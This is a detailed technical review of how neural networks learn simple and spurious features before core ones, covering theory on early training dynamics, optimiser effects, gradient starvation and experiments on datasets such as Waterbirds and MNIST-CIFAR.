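Early in training, a nonlinear network can behave almost exactly like a linear one. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a network with two fully connected layers. When the network's first layer and a linear model train with the same learning rate η, they make nearly the same predictions on both training data and new data for a number of steps proportional to (d log d)/η, where *d* is the dimension of the input. If the data vary by a comparable amount in every direction, this is long enough for the linear model to come close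 to its best possible fit. When both layers train, the matching model also uses the length of the input vector.

The proof's only condition on the labels is that they are bounded, so the network approximates a linear model during this first period even if no linear function predicts the labels. A spurious feature with a linear boundary, such as a coloured patch in a fixed position, can therefore influence the output in this period, but a core feature that requires a nonlinear boundary cannot do so until later.

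The conditions on the inputs are stricter. *d* must be large, and the numbers of examples and hidden units must both be at least a slightly higher power of *d*, such as *d*^1.1. The inputs must be a linear mixture of independent variables, and no direction may have far more variance than the average direction. Photographs don't meet the last condition, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and overall brightness alone accounts for much of the variation. Hu and colleagues argue, with supporting experiments, that the early linear phase persists in deeper and convolutional networks, but the theorem does not cover those networks.

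Starting from much smaller weights leads to a different kind of simplicity. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, follow each hidden neuron separately. A neuron's incoming weights point in some direction in input space, and the neuron responds to examples that lie in that direction. For every direction *v*, a function G(v) measures how well the response of a neuron pointing that way correlates with the labels.

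While all the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero for every input, so no neuron affects another's gradient. Each neuron turns towards directions where G has a large magnitude, and its weights grow exponentially as it turns. Neurons that reach the directions where this magnitude is largest grow fastest and soon become much larger than the rest. The number of these directions depends on the data, not on the number of neurons, so a network with thousands of neurons behaves like one with only a few. Tsoy and Konstantinov also prove that these dominant neurons keep nearly the same directions while their weights grow to an ordinary size.

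Their main example is a dataset that no straight line can separate. Positive examples cluster around the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative ones around (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each cluster has one best direction, making four in total. With 20 hidden neurons and tight clusters, the chance that the network misses any of the four is at most about 1%. In a simulation with 4,096 neurons, almost all ended up pointing in one of these four directions, and the few exceptions had smaller weights.

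By symmetry, the best linear fit to this dataset (in squared loss) is zero everywhere, so a linear model would learn nothing from it. A network with very small initial weights therefore uses few directions early in training, but it need not be linear. The size of the initial weights partly determines whether the first phase of training favours linear features or just a small number of features.

These proofs assume gradient flow, initial weights that shrink towards zero and a slightly smoothed ReLU. Extending them to ordinary weights also requires that no training example is nearly perpendicular to any of the best directions. Tsoy and Konstantinov cover the end of training only for the four-cluster dataset, where they assume that a four-neuron network converges as expected. They checked this assumption numerically.

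Tsoy and Konstantinov tested the idea on images with a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. They trained a ResNet-18 for 256 epochs, starting from weights 32 times smaller than usual, on images in which the digit and the photograph always matched. At intervals, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's last layer, using images with randomly paired halves, to test whether the photograph's class could be decoded. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for the same kind of network trained on the photographs alone. The digit could be decoded with about 99% accuracy. With a light penalty on large weights in the linear classifier, accuracy on the photographs fell by about eight percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. The photograph's signal had probably become weaker in the last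 layer without disappearing.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study how a fully connected ReLU network of any depth leaves its first saddle point, where all weights are zero. Near that point, the loss falls faster in some directions of weight space than in others. They prove that in the direction of fastest escape, the later layers have nearly *rank one*. This means that all the neurons in a layer rise and fall together, so the layer passes on little more than a single number per example. These layers also behave almost linearly. The first few layers may be more complex, and in one of the paper's examples the first layer needs two independent components.

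The guarantee strengthens slowly with depth. The ratio between a layer's largest and second-largest singular values grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the layer's position, up to a constant, so the guaranteed ratio only doubles from the first layer to the sixteenth. The theorem also describes only the fastest escape direction, and gradient flow may settle on a slower one. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training then moves through a series of saddle points, with the network passing on one more independent number each time. For networks with one hidden layer, earlier work describes such a series in more detail. A first group of neurons grows together, and at later saddle points new groups appear or an existing group splits in two.

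A simplified *transformer* learns in a similar progression. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, combine information from different positions in a text through parallel units called attention heads. Dragutinović and colleagues adapt earlier proofs to show that gradient flow learns one head at a time when a transformer without nonlinear units is trained on a regression task from small initial weights.

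### The order in trained networks

Experiments with ordinary networks broadly agree with the theory. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Kalimeris, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the predictions of networks during training with those of a linear classifier. According to Hu and colleagues, in some natural settings the linear classifier accounted for almost everything the network had learned early in training. They set out to prove this finding.

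*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) describes another series of experiments, which ranks features by statistical moment. The experiments used synthetic datasets that matched real images in progressively more complex statistics. Early in training, networks trained on the simpler datasets did about as well on real images as networks trained on the real images themselves. The networks first used differences between class means, then covariances, and later higher moments.

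In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed this design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones, which gives more direct evidence about what an ordinary network uses. In one test, they edited the images of one class so that their means, or their means and covariances, matched those of another class. A bird image edited to have the statistics of truck images still looks roughly like a bird to a person, so if the network classifies it as a truck, it must be relying on the edited statistics.

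On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a network that ignored the edits would choose the new class far less than 10% of the time. Early in training, all the networks chose it much more often than that. When both means and covariances had changed, one modern convolutional network assigned over 40% of the images to the new class at its peak, after 1,024 steps (about two and a half epochs). For edits that mainly affected the distribution of each separate pixel, the peak came after 512 steps (just over one epoch).

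In the other test, Belrose and colleagues generated artificial images that kept only the simple statistics of each class. For the crudest images, they drew each pixel independently, which produced coloured noise with no shapes. Accuracy on these images peaked earlier and at a lower level than accuracy on images that also matched the class's covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training classified the noise more accurately than they did real photographs. Later in training, accuracy on the artificial images dropped, often below random guessing. Network size made little difference to these accuracy curves.

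The rise and fall resembles the path of S in the two-feature model, in that the networks came to depend on simple statistics within a few epochs and later depended on them less. But Belrose and colleagues did not separate core features from spurious ones. The average colour of a class depends on both the object and its usual surroundings, and on Waterbirds a difference in average colour would come largely from the background. It is reasonable to expect networks to rely heavily on the background early in training there, but Belrose and colleagues did not test this.

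Language models go through similar stages. Belrose and colleagues proved that once each token (a word or piece of a word) has a numerical code, the frequencies of single tokens, token pairs and longer sequences correspond exactly to the first, second and higher moments of text. They then tested Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI with saved copies from throughout training, on two kinds of artificial text. In the first, each token was drawn at random according to its overall frequency, and in the second, each token depended only on the one before.

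The models' loss reached its low point on the first kind of text and then on the second, both within the first few hundred steps. The loss then rose until about step 1,000. In the larger models it fell again later, probably because they had learned to pick up the statistics of a passage while processing it. A network can stop using a simple statistic without losing the ability to use it.

Chang and Bergen (2025) found that, in language models, a small part of the network predicts the next word from the current word alone. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this part forms early in training. It also describes a 2025 study by Michaelov and colleagues, in which the predictions of language models of several sizes and architectures followed the frequencies of single words very early in training, then of word pairs, then of triples.

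### Frequency as a rival explanation

Biderman and colleagues raise the open possibility that networks just learn the most frequent patterns first, and that these may happen to be simple in natural data or in the data people choose to collect. If so, the order in which networks learn features would not reflect a preference for simplicity.

The objection is strongest for language. A pair of words occurs at least as often as any triple that contains it, so simplicity and frequency always predict the same learning order. The tests with image statistics do not separate the two either, because the simple statistics are also widespread in the natural images they use.

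In the linear model, a feature's frequency and magnitude both affect how fast it is learned. Suppose a feature has magnitude *b* in a share *q* of the images, always agrees with the label there, and is absent from the rest. Its contribution initially grows at the rate q·b², so a feature that is twice as strong but present in a quarter as many images starts off at the same speed. Frequency is therefore part of the explanation, but not all of it. Hermann and colleagues changed which feature their networks relied on by amplifying one of two equally predictive features, even though both were present in every example.

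This leaves open how much of the order in which a network learns features from a natural dataset comes from each cause. The distinction matters less for finding spurious features early than it does for theory. A background that appears behind 95% of the birds of each kind is both frequent and simple, and either property would help the network learn it early.

### The optimiser changes the order

The theory so far assumes that weights move along the gradient. An *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into steps, and most large networks now use one other than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam, the usual default, divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Muon is a newer optimiser that several developers of language models have adopted for its speed. It decomposes each layer's update, which is a table of numbers, into links whose strengths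 are called singular values. It then sets every non-zero singular value to 1, so a weak link receives as large a step as a strong one.

Building on a proof by Vasudeva and colleagues, Dragutinović and colleagues analyze a two-layer linear network trained with a simplified version of Muon. The learned amount of every link grows as t² until it reaches its own limit *s*. For singular values of 3 and 1, both links reach 1 at *t* = 1. The weaker link is then complete, and the stronger one finishes at *t* = 1.73. This removes the plateaus, which makes training faster, but it also removes the order in which gradient descent learns strong links before weak ones. Adam has no equally simple solution, but a common simplification of it behaves the same way in a more restricted linear network.

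Learning features in order can help a network find structure that its tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations, which shared one hidden layer and one underlying task. They trained it on 14 of the 49 possible pairings. With SGD, the network gave the right answers on all 49. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 training pairings perfectly but did poorly on the others. A similar contrast appeared in a small transformer that had to continue number sequences, but when the researchers added standard components such as layer normalisation, or changed the loss to cross-entropy, SGD also failed to generalise.

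Their experiment on spurious features uses MNIST digits. Each digit has its own extra pixel, lit in the same place in every training image of that digit. The digit and the pixel both predict the label perfectly and are equally frequent. They trained a small convolutional network on these images for ten epochs with each optimiser, using the best learning rate they found for it. To see which feature the network followed, they tested it on images where the pixel belonged to a different digit.

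With the pixel at its standard brightness, the network trained with SGD relied almost entirely on the digit for much of training and began to use the pixel late. The network trained with Muon used both from early on. On the conflicting images, the final SGD network followed the digit more often, while the final Muon network followed the pixel more often. Both patterns had stabilised and showed no sign of reversing when the researchers extended training to 100 epochs. Both features could be decoded from the last hidden layer of both networks throughout training, so the networks differed in how strongly their output depended on each feature.

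SGD learned the digit before the single pixel, which is hard to explain under several definitions of simplicity. The pixel needs fewer linear pieces and a shorter description than the shape of a digit. But a handwritten digit covers many bright pixels, so its total magnitude is much greater. SGD learned the feature with the greater magnitude first, as the two-feature model predicts.

Dragutinović and colleagues then varied the brightness of the pixel and compared each network's peak accuracy during training, measured on digits without the extra pixel. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, but as the pixel became brighter, SGD began to learn it first and fell behind. When only 95% or 90% of the training images had the extra pixel, all three optimisers were almost perfect on plain digits, so the researchers compared them on the conflicting images instead. SGD was again the most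 accurate at low brightness, but its accuracy fell more than that of Muon and Adam as the brightness rose.

Earlier studies concluded that the simplicity bias of SGD makes it worse than Adam or Muon when spurious features are present. That may well be true for their datasets, in which the spurious feature was dominant. The new result contradicts the general claim, but it comes from a single small network with an artificial pixel as the spurious feature. Peak accuracy also overstates what someone could achieve in practice, because without a test set free of the spurious feature they would not know when to stop training.

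The faint pixel is the more troubling case for early detection. Methods that look for spurious features in the first epochs assume that the feature learned first is spurious. With SGD and a faint pixel, the network learned the digit first, so such a method would single out the core feature. With Muon, the early output already depended on both the digit and the pixel, so examples on which they disagree might not stand out as clearly. Dragutinović and colleagues did not test any detection method, so it is unknown how much accuracy such methods would lose in either case.

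## What an early spurious feature does to the core feature

Once a network has learned to use the background, it labels most of its training photographs correctly, and those photographs then contribute much less to further training. The network has to learn to recognize the bird from the signal that remains. The amount of remaining signal depends heavily on how strongly the background correlates with the label, and in some experiments the finished network did not use the core feature at all.

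### How a learned feature weakens the signal

Under cross-entropy loss, each example influences the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. An untrained network gives each of two classes about 50%, so every example starts with an influence of about 0.5. Suppose the network then learns to use the background, and this moves the logit for a photograph of a duck on a lake to 3 in favour of "waterbird". The probability rises to 95%, and the photograph's influence falls to 0.05, a tenth of its starting value. The factor 1 − p appears in the gradient for every weight, including the weights that could learn to detect a duck's bill. Learning one feature therefore slows the learning of every other feature that would help on the same photographs.

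Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, and Pezeshki and colleagues formalised it in 2021. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) describe gradient starvation as a possible cause of simplicity bias in very wide networks whose weights barely change during training, but they find Pezeshki's conditions hard to interpret.

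A minority example gains influence instead. If the forest background in a photograph of a duck moves the logit to 3 in favour of "landbird", the model gives the correct label, "waterbird", a probability of only 5%, and the photograph's influence rises to 0.95.

Qiu and colleagues calculated the net effect of the two changes. Suppose one part of the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible, while the rest still outputs roughly zero. At correlation strength λ, the best prediction from that feature alone gives probability λ to the label it indicates. The corresponding logit is log(λ/(1 − λ)). The two kinds of example then contribute

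majority examples: share λ × influence (1 − λ)

minority examples: share (1 − λ) × influence λ

The core feature indicates the correct label in both cases, so the contributions add up to 2λ(1 − λ). If the spurious feature carried no information about the label, the output would still be zero on every example and the total would be 0.5. The gradient for the core feature is therefore multiplied by

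2λ(1 − λ) / 0.5 = 4λ(1 − λ)

| Correlation strength λ | Logit from the spurious feature | Factor when the network starts on the core feature | Factor once the core feature is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

At a correlation strength of 99%, the network initially learns the core feature at one twenty-fifth of the normal speed, and at 100% the initial speed is zero.

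The majority and minority contributions are equal at every value of λ. On Waterbirds, the 240 minority photographs would together influence the core feature as much as the 4,555 majority photographs, or about 19 times as much per photograph. The little signal that remains therefore depends heavily on those 240 photographs.

### Why unlearning is slow

The factor of 4λ(1 − λ) applies only while the network barely uses the core feature. For the training after that, let C and S be the contributions of the core and spurious features, as in the two-feature model, but to a logit trained with cross-entropy. The network still gets the minority examples right once C is larger than S.

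The value of S that minimises the average loss depends on C. When C is zero, this best S is log(λ/(1 − λ)), as before. Qiu and colleagues write that it falls to zero as C grows without limit, but minimising their loss formula gives a limit of half the starting value. At λ = 0.9, the best S declines from 2.2 towards 1.1. The network corrects its errors on the minority examples because C grows past S, and the spurious feature still affects the logit throughout.

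The same calculation gives the last column of the table. As C grows, the factor multiplying the core feature's gradient rises from 4λ(1 − λ) to its square root, so the slowdown is greatest at the start.

It can still last a long time. Take a core feature of magnitude 1, trained by gradient flow, with S always at its best value. At λ = 0.9, C overtakes S when both are about 1.4, at roughly *t* = 10. At λ = 0.99, they have to reach about 2.6, which takes until roughly *t* = 165. Having a tenth as many minority examples makes the network take about sixteen times as long to classify them correctly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur discuss this kind of slow unlearning under the name *statistical skew* in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). (They also describe a geometric skew, which matters more for the effect of model size.)

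### Experiments with Boolean features

To test whether real training follows this pattern, Qiu and colleagues built datasets from their Boolean functions. In each example, some inputs determine the core feature, others determine the spurious feature, and the rest are noise. The label always equals the core feature, and the two features agree with probability λ. Both features are parities in one set of experiments and staircases in the other.

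They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. In the main experiments, they gave it fresh examples at every step so that it could not memorise any. They then measured the network's *core correlation* on examples where the two features are independent. Core correlation is the share of predictions that match the core feature minus the share that do not, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They measured the spurious correlation the same way.

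In a typical parity experiment, the spurious feature had degree 4, the core feature had degree 10, and λ was 0.9. The network came to depend fully on the spurious parity before it learned any of the core parity. The gradient at the start of training explains this order. An untrained neuron is on when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive, so it behaves much like a majority vote. The gradient for a spurious input depends on how strongly that vote correlates with the product of the other three spurious inputs, while the gradient for a core input depends on the vote's correlation with the product of the other nine core inputs. Majority votes correlate much less with long products than with short ones, so the core inputs start with a far weaker signal.

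The signal on a spurious input grows stronger relative to the signal on a core input as the number of inputs increases. With the exact coefficients for degrees 4 and 10 at λ = 0.9, it is about 16 times stronger with 21 inputs in total and about 6,000 times stronger with 101. Qiu and colleagues prove that a network trained one layer at a time learns the spurious parity when the core parity has a much higher degree, but they do not have a proof for the whole course of training.

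Staircases behave differently. The first term of a staircase is a single input, so even a core staircase of degree 14 has an easy part that the network can learn from the start. With a spurious staircase of degree 7, the network learned both features at the same time, though at different rates. (This is a problem for methods that infer groups from early predictions.)

Qiu and colleagues measured the delay by counting the epochs until the core correlation reached 0.95, averaged over 30 runs. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, which fits the calculation above, because the network learns a simple spurious feature sooner and the core gradient shrinks sooner. The strength of the spurious correlation made little difference up to about 0.8, but above that the delay increased sharply. They suggest that this threshold exists because a spurious feature needs a certain correlation strength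 before its initial gradient exceeds that of the core feature, and because a strong correlation makes the spurious feature harder to unlearn. The shape of 4λ(1 − λ) may also explain part of the threshold. Its reciprocal, which estimates how much longer the network needs at first, is 1.04 at λ = 0.6 and 1.6 at λ = 0.8, but 2.8 at 0.9 and 25 at 0.99.

With unlimited data, the spurious feature only delays learning of the core feature. With only 20,000 parity examples, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended strongly on the random starting weights. Results for staircases varied less between runs, but a higher correlation strength reduced the final core correlation there too.

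Different neurons learned the spurious and core features. Almost all the neurons that had large weights on the spurious inputs early in training kept them to the end. The neurons that eventually learned the core feature had not contributed to the early rise of the spurious feature.

An idealised calculation suggests why the first group of neurons does not switch. Suppose each of a neuron's weights on the spurious inputs is larger than all its weights on the core inputs combined. Qiu and colleagues treat such a neuron as turning on and off with the spurious inputs alone. The gradient for its core weights then averages to zero, so the neuron cannot start learning the core feature. In a small network, the spurious feature might occupy so many neurons that too few are left for the core feature.

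The network often kept the spurious feature after learning the core feature. When λ was high, the researchers could still decode the spurious parity from the hidden layer after long training, even with a penalty on large weights. At λ of about 0.6, the spurious parity faded as the network learned the core feature. A difference in this direction is expected from the balance between C and S, since the best S at λ = 0.6 starts at only 0.4.

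### Networks that ignore complex features

Shah and colleagues report that, in their datasets, the trained networks did not use the complex features at all, even though those features predicted the label perfectly. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the networks learn complex features later.

Their evidence comes from a shuffling test, similar to the one that Marty and colleagues later used. A shuffled feature keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the label. If shuffling a feature lowers accuracy to 50% in a two-class task, the network depends on that feature. If shuffling all the *other* features changes neither the accuracy nor the logits, the network relies on it alone.

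One synthetic dataset had 50 dimensions, made up of one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. A second combined one five-slab feature with many seven-slab ones. Each feature was enough to predict every label. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave the same results. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the complex features together had no effect on how well they separated the classes. In the fully connected networks the researchers examined more closely, even the logits stayed essentially the same when the complex features were shuffled.

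The networks were large enough and had enough data to learn the complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy. A network with 2,000 hidden neurons still relied on the one simple, linear feature even when the data also contained 249 complex features.

Four standard image networks all used only the digit when trained on MNIST-CIFAR, where each image shows either a 0 above an automobile or a 1 above a truck. Shuffling the photographs left the logits almost unchanged, although one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. A network like this would be just as confident about a 0 above a truck as about a 0 above an automobile, so its confidence could not be used to detect the mismatch.

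The networks were also easy to fool because they relied on so little of the input. Shah and colleagues searched for one small change that would cause errors when added to any image. For a DenseNet-121 trained on MNIST-CIFAR, 99.3% of the change they found was in the digit. Training on deliberately altered examples did not make networks use the complex features, and neither did averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks.

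Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The data have d coordinates, of which one is linear, one is 3-slab and the many others are pure noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the network makes almost no errors on new examples. Its weights on the linear coordinate are then roughly √d times as large as those on the 3-slab coordinate, which have barely moved from their starting values.

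The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any example classified correctly by a large enough margin. Such an example has no influence on the weights, so gradient starvation is more severe than under cross-entropy, where the influence shrinks but never reaches zero. The experiments show that networks can ignore complex features under ordinary training too.

### A simple feature that predicts less well

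In all these cases the simple feature predicted the label perfectly, so the networks lost no accuracy on ordinary test examples by ignoring the other features. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which relying on the simple feature alone lowers accuracy. Its one linear coordinate is the noisy feature mentioned earlier, which in 10% of the examples falls in a narrow band around zero and carries no information about the label. A classifier that uses only this coordinate can reach at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other coordinates is a 7-slab feature that predicts every label correctly.

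Networks with one or two hidden layers reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on test examples, and shuffling the linear coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. They misclassified about 5% of the examples, errors they could have avoided by using any one of the slab features. These results came from the best settings found in a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay.

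The same networks reached between 98.4% and 99.9% accuracy on the training examples. The linear coordinate cannot account for that, and the networks did not use the slab features, so they must have memorised most of the ambiguous examples. This probably explains why they never learned the slab features. The sample was large enough for networks to learn them when every example contributed, but with the linear coordinate present, only about a tenth of the examples kept a strong influence, and the networks could fit those individually.

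### Dependence on a few directions

The shuffling test only works if you know where each feature is, which is easy for an image made by joining two halves but not for an ordinary photograph. Morwani and colleagues replaced named features with directions in the input space. By their definition, a network shows simplicity bias if its output depends almost entirely on a few directions, even though another network could reach high accuracy using only the remaining ones.

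The experiment tests whether the network depends on a few chosen directions. It combines the part of one input that lies along those directions with the rest of a second input. If the network gives the mixture the same label as the first input, it depends on the chosen directions.

They also extended the theory with a main theorem that assumes the coordinates are independent within each class. One coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold and a sufficiently wide gap. No other coordinate can do this, but at least one separates the classes with a nonlinear boundary. If the network is infinitely wide and gradient flow on cross-entropy converges, the final network uses only the coordinate that separates the classes linearly, however many others separate them nonlinearly.

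This theorem describes the end of training, so training for longer would not help the network learn the complex features. Gradient flow converges to the network with the largest margin, meaning the one whose lowest score on any example is as high as possible for weights of a given total size. Under these conditions, weight on the linear coordinate raises that lowest score more than the same weight on a complex coordinate. The linear coordinate is a perfect predictor here, though, as it is in most of Shah's datasets.

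In their experiments, Morwani and colleagues used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and kept it fixed. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on the 2,048 numbers the ResNet computes for each image.

| Dataset | Directions kept | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Mixtures labelled like the input that supplied the kept directions | Mixtures labelled like the input that supplied the rest |
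|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet. The last two columns show how often the network's prediction matches the true label of the relevant input. On Waterbirds, three of the 2,048 directions determined almost every prediction. The 62.5% in the last column is no better than chance, because about 77% of the birds are landbirds, so two randomly chosen birds have the same label 64% of the time.

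The researchers then removed those directions and trained a new network on what was left. The new network reached 89.9% on Waterbirds and 99.0% on MNIST-CIFAR, close to the first network's 90.3% and 99.7%, so the first network had left a great deal of useful information unused.

The first network may still have used the birds, because its three directions may carry information about both the bird and the background, which Morwani and colleagues did not separate. Their Waterbirds figures also weight each group by its share of the training set, so they are a poor measure of performance on the worst group. A small number of directions is not surprising by itself, because any linear classifier for two classes depends on just one. The second network's performance without those three directions is more informative.

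### Reading the core feature from the last layer

Other experiments suggest that networks learn more about the core feature than their predictions show. In *last-layer retraining*, researchers train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze every layer except the last and fit a new last layer on data in which all groups are equally common. The new layer only computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so it cannot create a core feature that the network lacks. If the retrained network does well on minority examples, the original network had already represented the core feature in a form that a linear classifier can use.

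Qiu and colleagues report that this simple procedure achieved state-of-the-art results on many of the standard benchmarks. They credit the finding to two papers, the one by Kirichenko and colleagues and *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022). *Reliance*, which shuffling measures, therefore differs from decodability, because a network can represent the bird clearly and still base its output mostly on the background.

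The Boolean networks show how retraining changes the output. Because separate neurons handle the two features, Qiu and colleagues could compare the average size of the last-layer weights on each group of neurons:

| | Weight on core neurons | Weight on spurious neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Parity, retrained on the skewed data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
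| Parity, retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Staircase, before retraining | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| Staircase, retrained on the skewed data | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| Staircase, retrained on balanced data | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

Retraining on balanced data removes nearly all the weight on the spurious neurons. The formula for the best spurious logit predicts this, since log(λ/(1 − λ)) is zero at λ = 0.5. Retraining on the original skewed data also helped when combined with a heavy penalty on large weights. Retraining helped most early in training, when the output relied most on the spurious feature, and most of the improvement came from the first few balanced examples.

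Qiu and colleagues looked for the same division in image networks by retraining the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. Each time, they counted the neurons with sizeable weights. On Waterbirds, they found 135 neurons for the core feature and 72 for the spurious feature, with 6 in both sets. The counts were 149 and 134 on CelebA, with 12 in both, and 86 and 81 on MNIST-CIFAR, with 5 in both.

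They take the small overlap as a sign that the network keeps the features apart, but it is weak evidence of that. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in that layer, and two random sets of these sizes would share about 5 neurons on Waterbirds, 10 on CelebA and 3 on MNIST-CIFAR. The observed overlap is at least that large.

The decoding results show that a linear classifier could read the core feature from all three networks without much help from neurons that also served the spurious feature. In the retrained Waterbirds network, the core correlation was 0.83, which corresponds to about 92% accuracy on balanced data, and it fell to 0.78 without the 6 shared neurons. For CelebA, it fell from 0.81 to 0.79 without the shared neurons, and for MNIST-CIFAR it stayed at 0.80.

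Much of this success may come from pretraining, however. The Waterbirds networks in these studies usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. Qiu and colleagues note that the core feature is often highly decodable in these networks before they are trained on the new task. When they started from random weights, the network did not learn the core feature of Waterbirds at all. Decoding the bird from a pretrained network therefore shows that training on Waterbirds did not destroy the feature, but not that a network could have learned it from Waterbirds alone.

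Retraining the last layer also recovered less when the spurious feature was nearly as complex as the core one. A new last layer cannot fully make up for a core feature that the earlier layers have learned poorly. In a harder version of MNIST-CIFAR, the core feature distinguishes cats from dogs, and the spurious feature distinguishes trucks from automobiles, with a correlation strength of 95%. The core correlation was 0.55 after retraining on balanced data, compared with 0.70 for a network trained on balanced data from the beginning. On a staircase dataset with degrees 10 and 14, the figures were 0.62 and 0.76.

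### Perfect and imperfect correlation

Correlation strength explains much of why Shah's networks did not use the complex features, while last-layer retraining often shows that a network has represented the core feature well. In most of Shah's datasets the simple feature is a perfect predictor, so there are no minority examples, the factor 4λ(1 − λ) is zero, and no training example favors the core feature over the simple one. Waterbirds, CelebA and Qiu's Boolean data all contain minority examples, which continue to influence training strongly for as long as the network misclassifies them.

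The studies also measured different things. Shah and colleagues tested which features the output relies on, but a network can still represent a feature that its output doesn't use. In the MNIST-CIFAR experiment by Tsoy and Konstantinov, the photograph's class remained partly decodable despite the perfect correlation, though much less than in a network trained on the photographs alone.

Imperfect correlation alone does not guarantee that a network will learn the core feature. In Shah's dataset with the noisy linear coordinate, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, yet the networks still ignored features that were always correct. Qiu's networks learned the core feature perfectly even at a correlation strength of 99%. The main difference is probably that Qiu's networks saw new examples at every step, so they could reduce their errors on minority examples only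 by learning something general. Shah's networks saw the same ambiguous examples repeatedly and could memorise them. The failed parity runs on 20,000 examples are consistent with this explanation.

The number of training examples that break the correlation therefore matters as well as their percentage. A dataset of a million images at λ = 0.99 contains 10,000 minority examples, while Waterbirds at λ = 0.95 contains 240. The gradient factor is nearly five times smaller in the larger dataset, so the network would learn the core feature more slowly at first, but it would be much harder for it to memorise the minority examples instead of learning that feature.

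### Changing the outcome

If the core feature gets too little signal because of how training proceeds, a different training procedure might change the result without group labels. The simplest change is to the learning rate. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained networks at a wide range of learning rates in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (ICCV 2025). They used synthetic data, including parities, and image datasets such as Colored MNIST, a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, Waterbirds and CelebA. The networks ranged from small fully connected ones to a Wide ResNet-101.

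In the reported experiments, larger learning rates consistently made the networks more robust to spurious correlations. The networks were also more compressible, meaning the researchers could remove many neurons without losing much accuracy.

Their clearest example is Double MNIST, in which each image has a dim digit on the left and a bright one on the right. The dim digit is the core feature, and the bright one disagrees with the label in 2.5% of training images. The researchers used integrated gradients, which divides a network's output among the input pixels, to see which pixels affected a prediction. Networks trained with large learning rates were more likely to base their predictions on the dim digit, while those trained with small learning rates followed the bright one.

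Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to minority examples that the network gets wrong with high confidence. The loss formula shows how such errors could matter. Suppose that at λ = 0.9 a series of large steps pushes the spurious logit to 4, past its best value of 2.2. Majority examples then have an influence of 0.02 each, and minority examples have 0.98. The minority supplies 86% of the gradient for the core feature, up from half at 2.2, and the gradient for the spurious feature reverses and starts to reduce it. The total gradient for the core feature is smaller than at 2.2, at 0.11 instead of 0.18, so the benefit would have to come from the larger steps and the reversed gradient for the spurious feature.

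This explanation depends on having minority examples, which break the correlation. They made up between 2.5% and 10% of the training images in the datasets built for these tests. If the correlation were 100%, the network would have no such examples to get confidently wrong. Even when the correlation is imperfect, a larger learning rate doesn't always help. Shah's search over training settings included the learning rate, but it did not fix the networks' failure on the noisy linear data.

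Another approach is to prevent a network from using the directions that an earlier one relied on. This can work even when the spurious feature matches the label in 100% of training examples, because it does not depend on minority examples. Morwani and colleagues trained a second network this way and averaged its logits with those of the first. The pair was more robust to random noise added to the inputs than a pair of independently trained networks. When two networks were trained independently on Waterbirds, the less accurate one correctly classified only 2.9% of the examples that the more accurate one got wrong. The figure rose to 14.5% when the second network was trained on the remaining directions. Morwani and colleagues did not report worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear how much the pair would help with ducks in forests.

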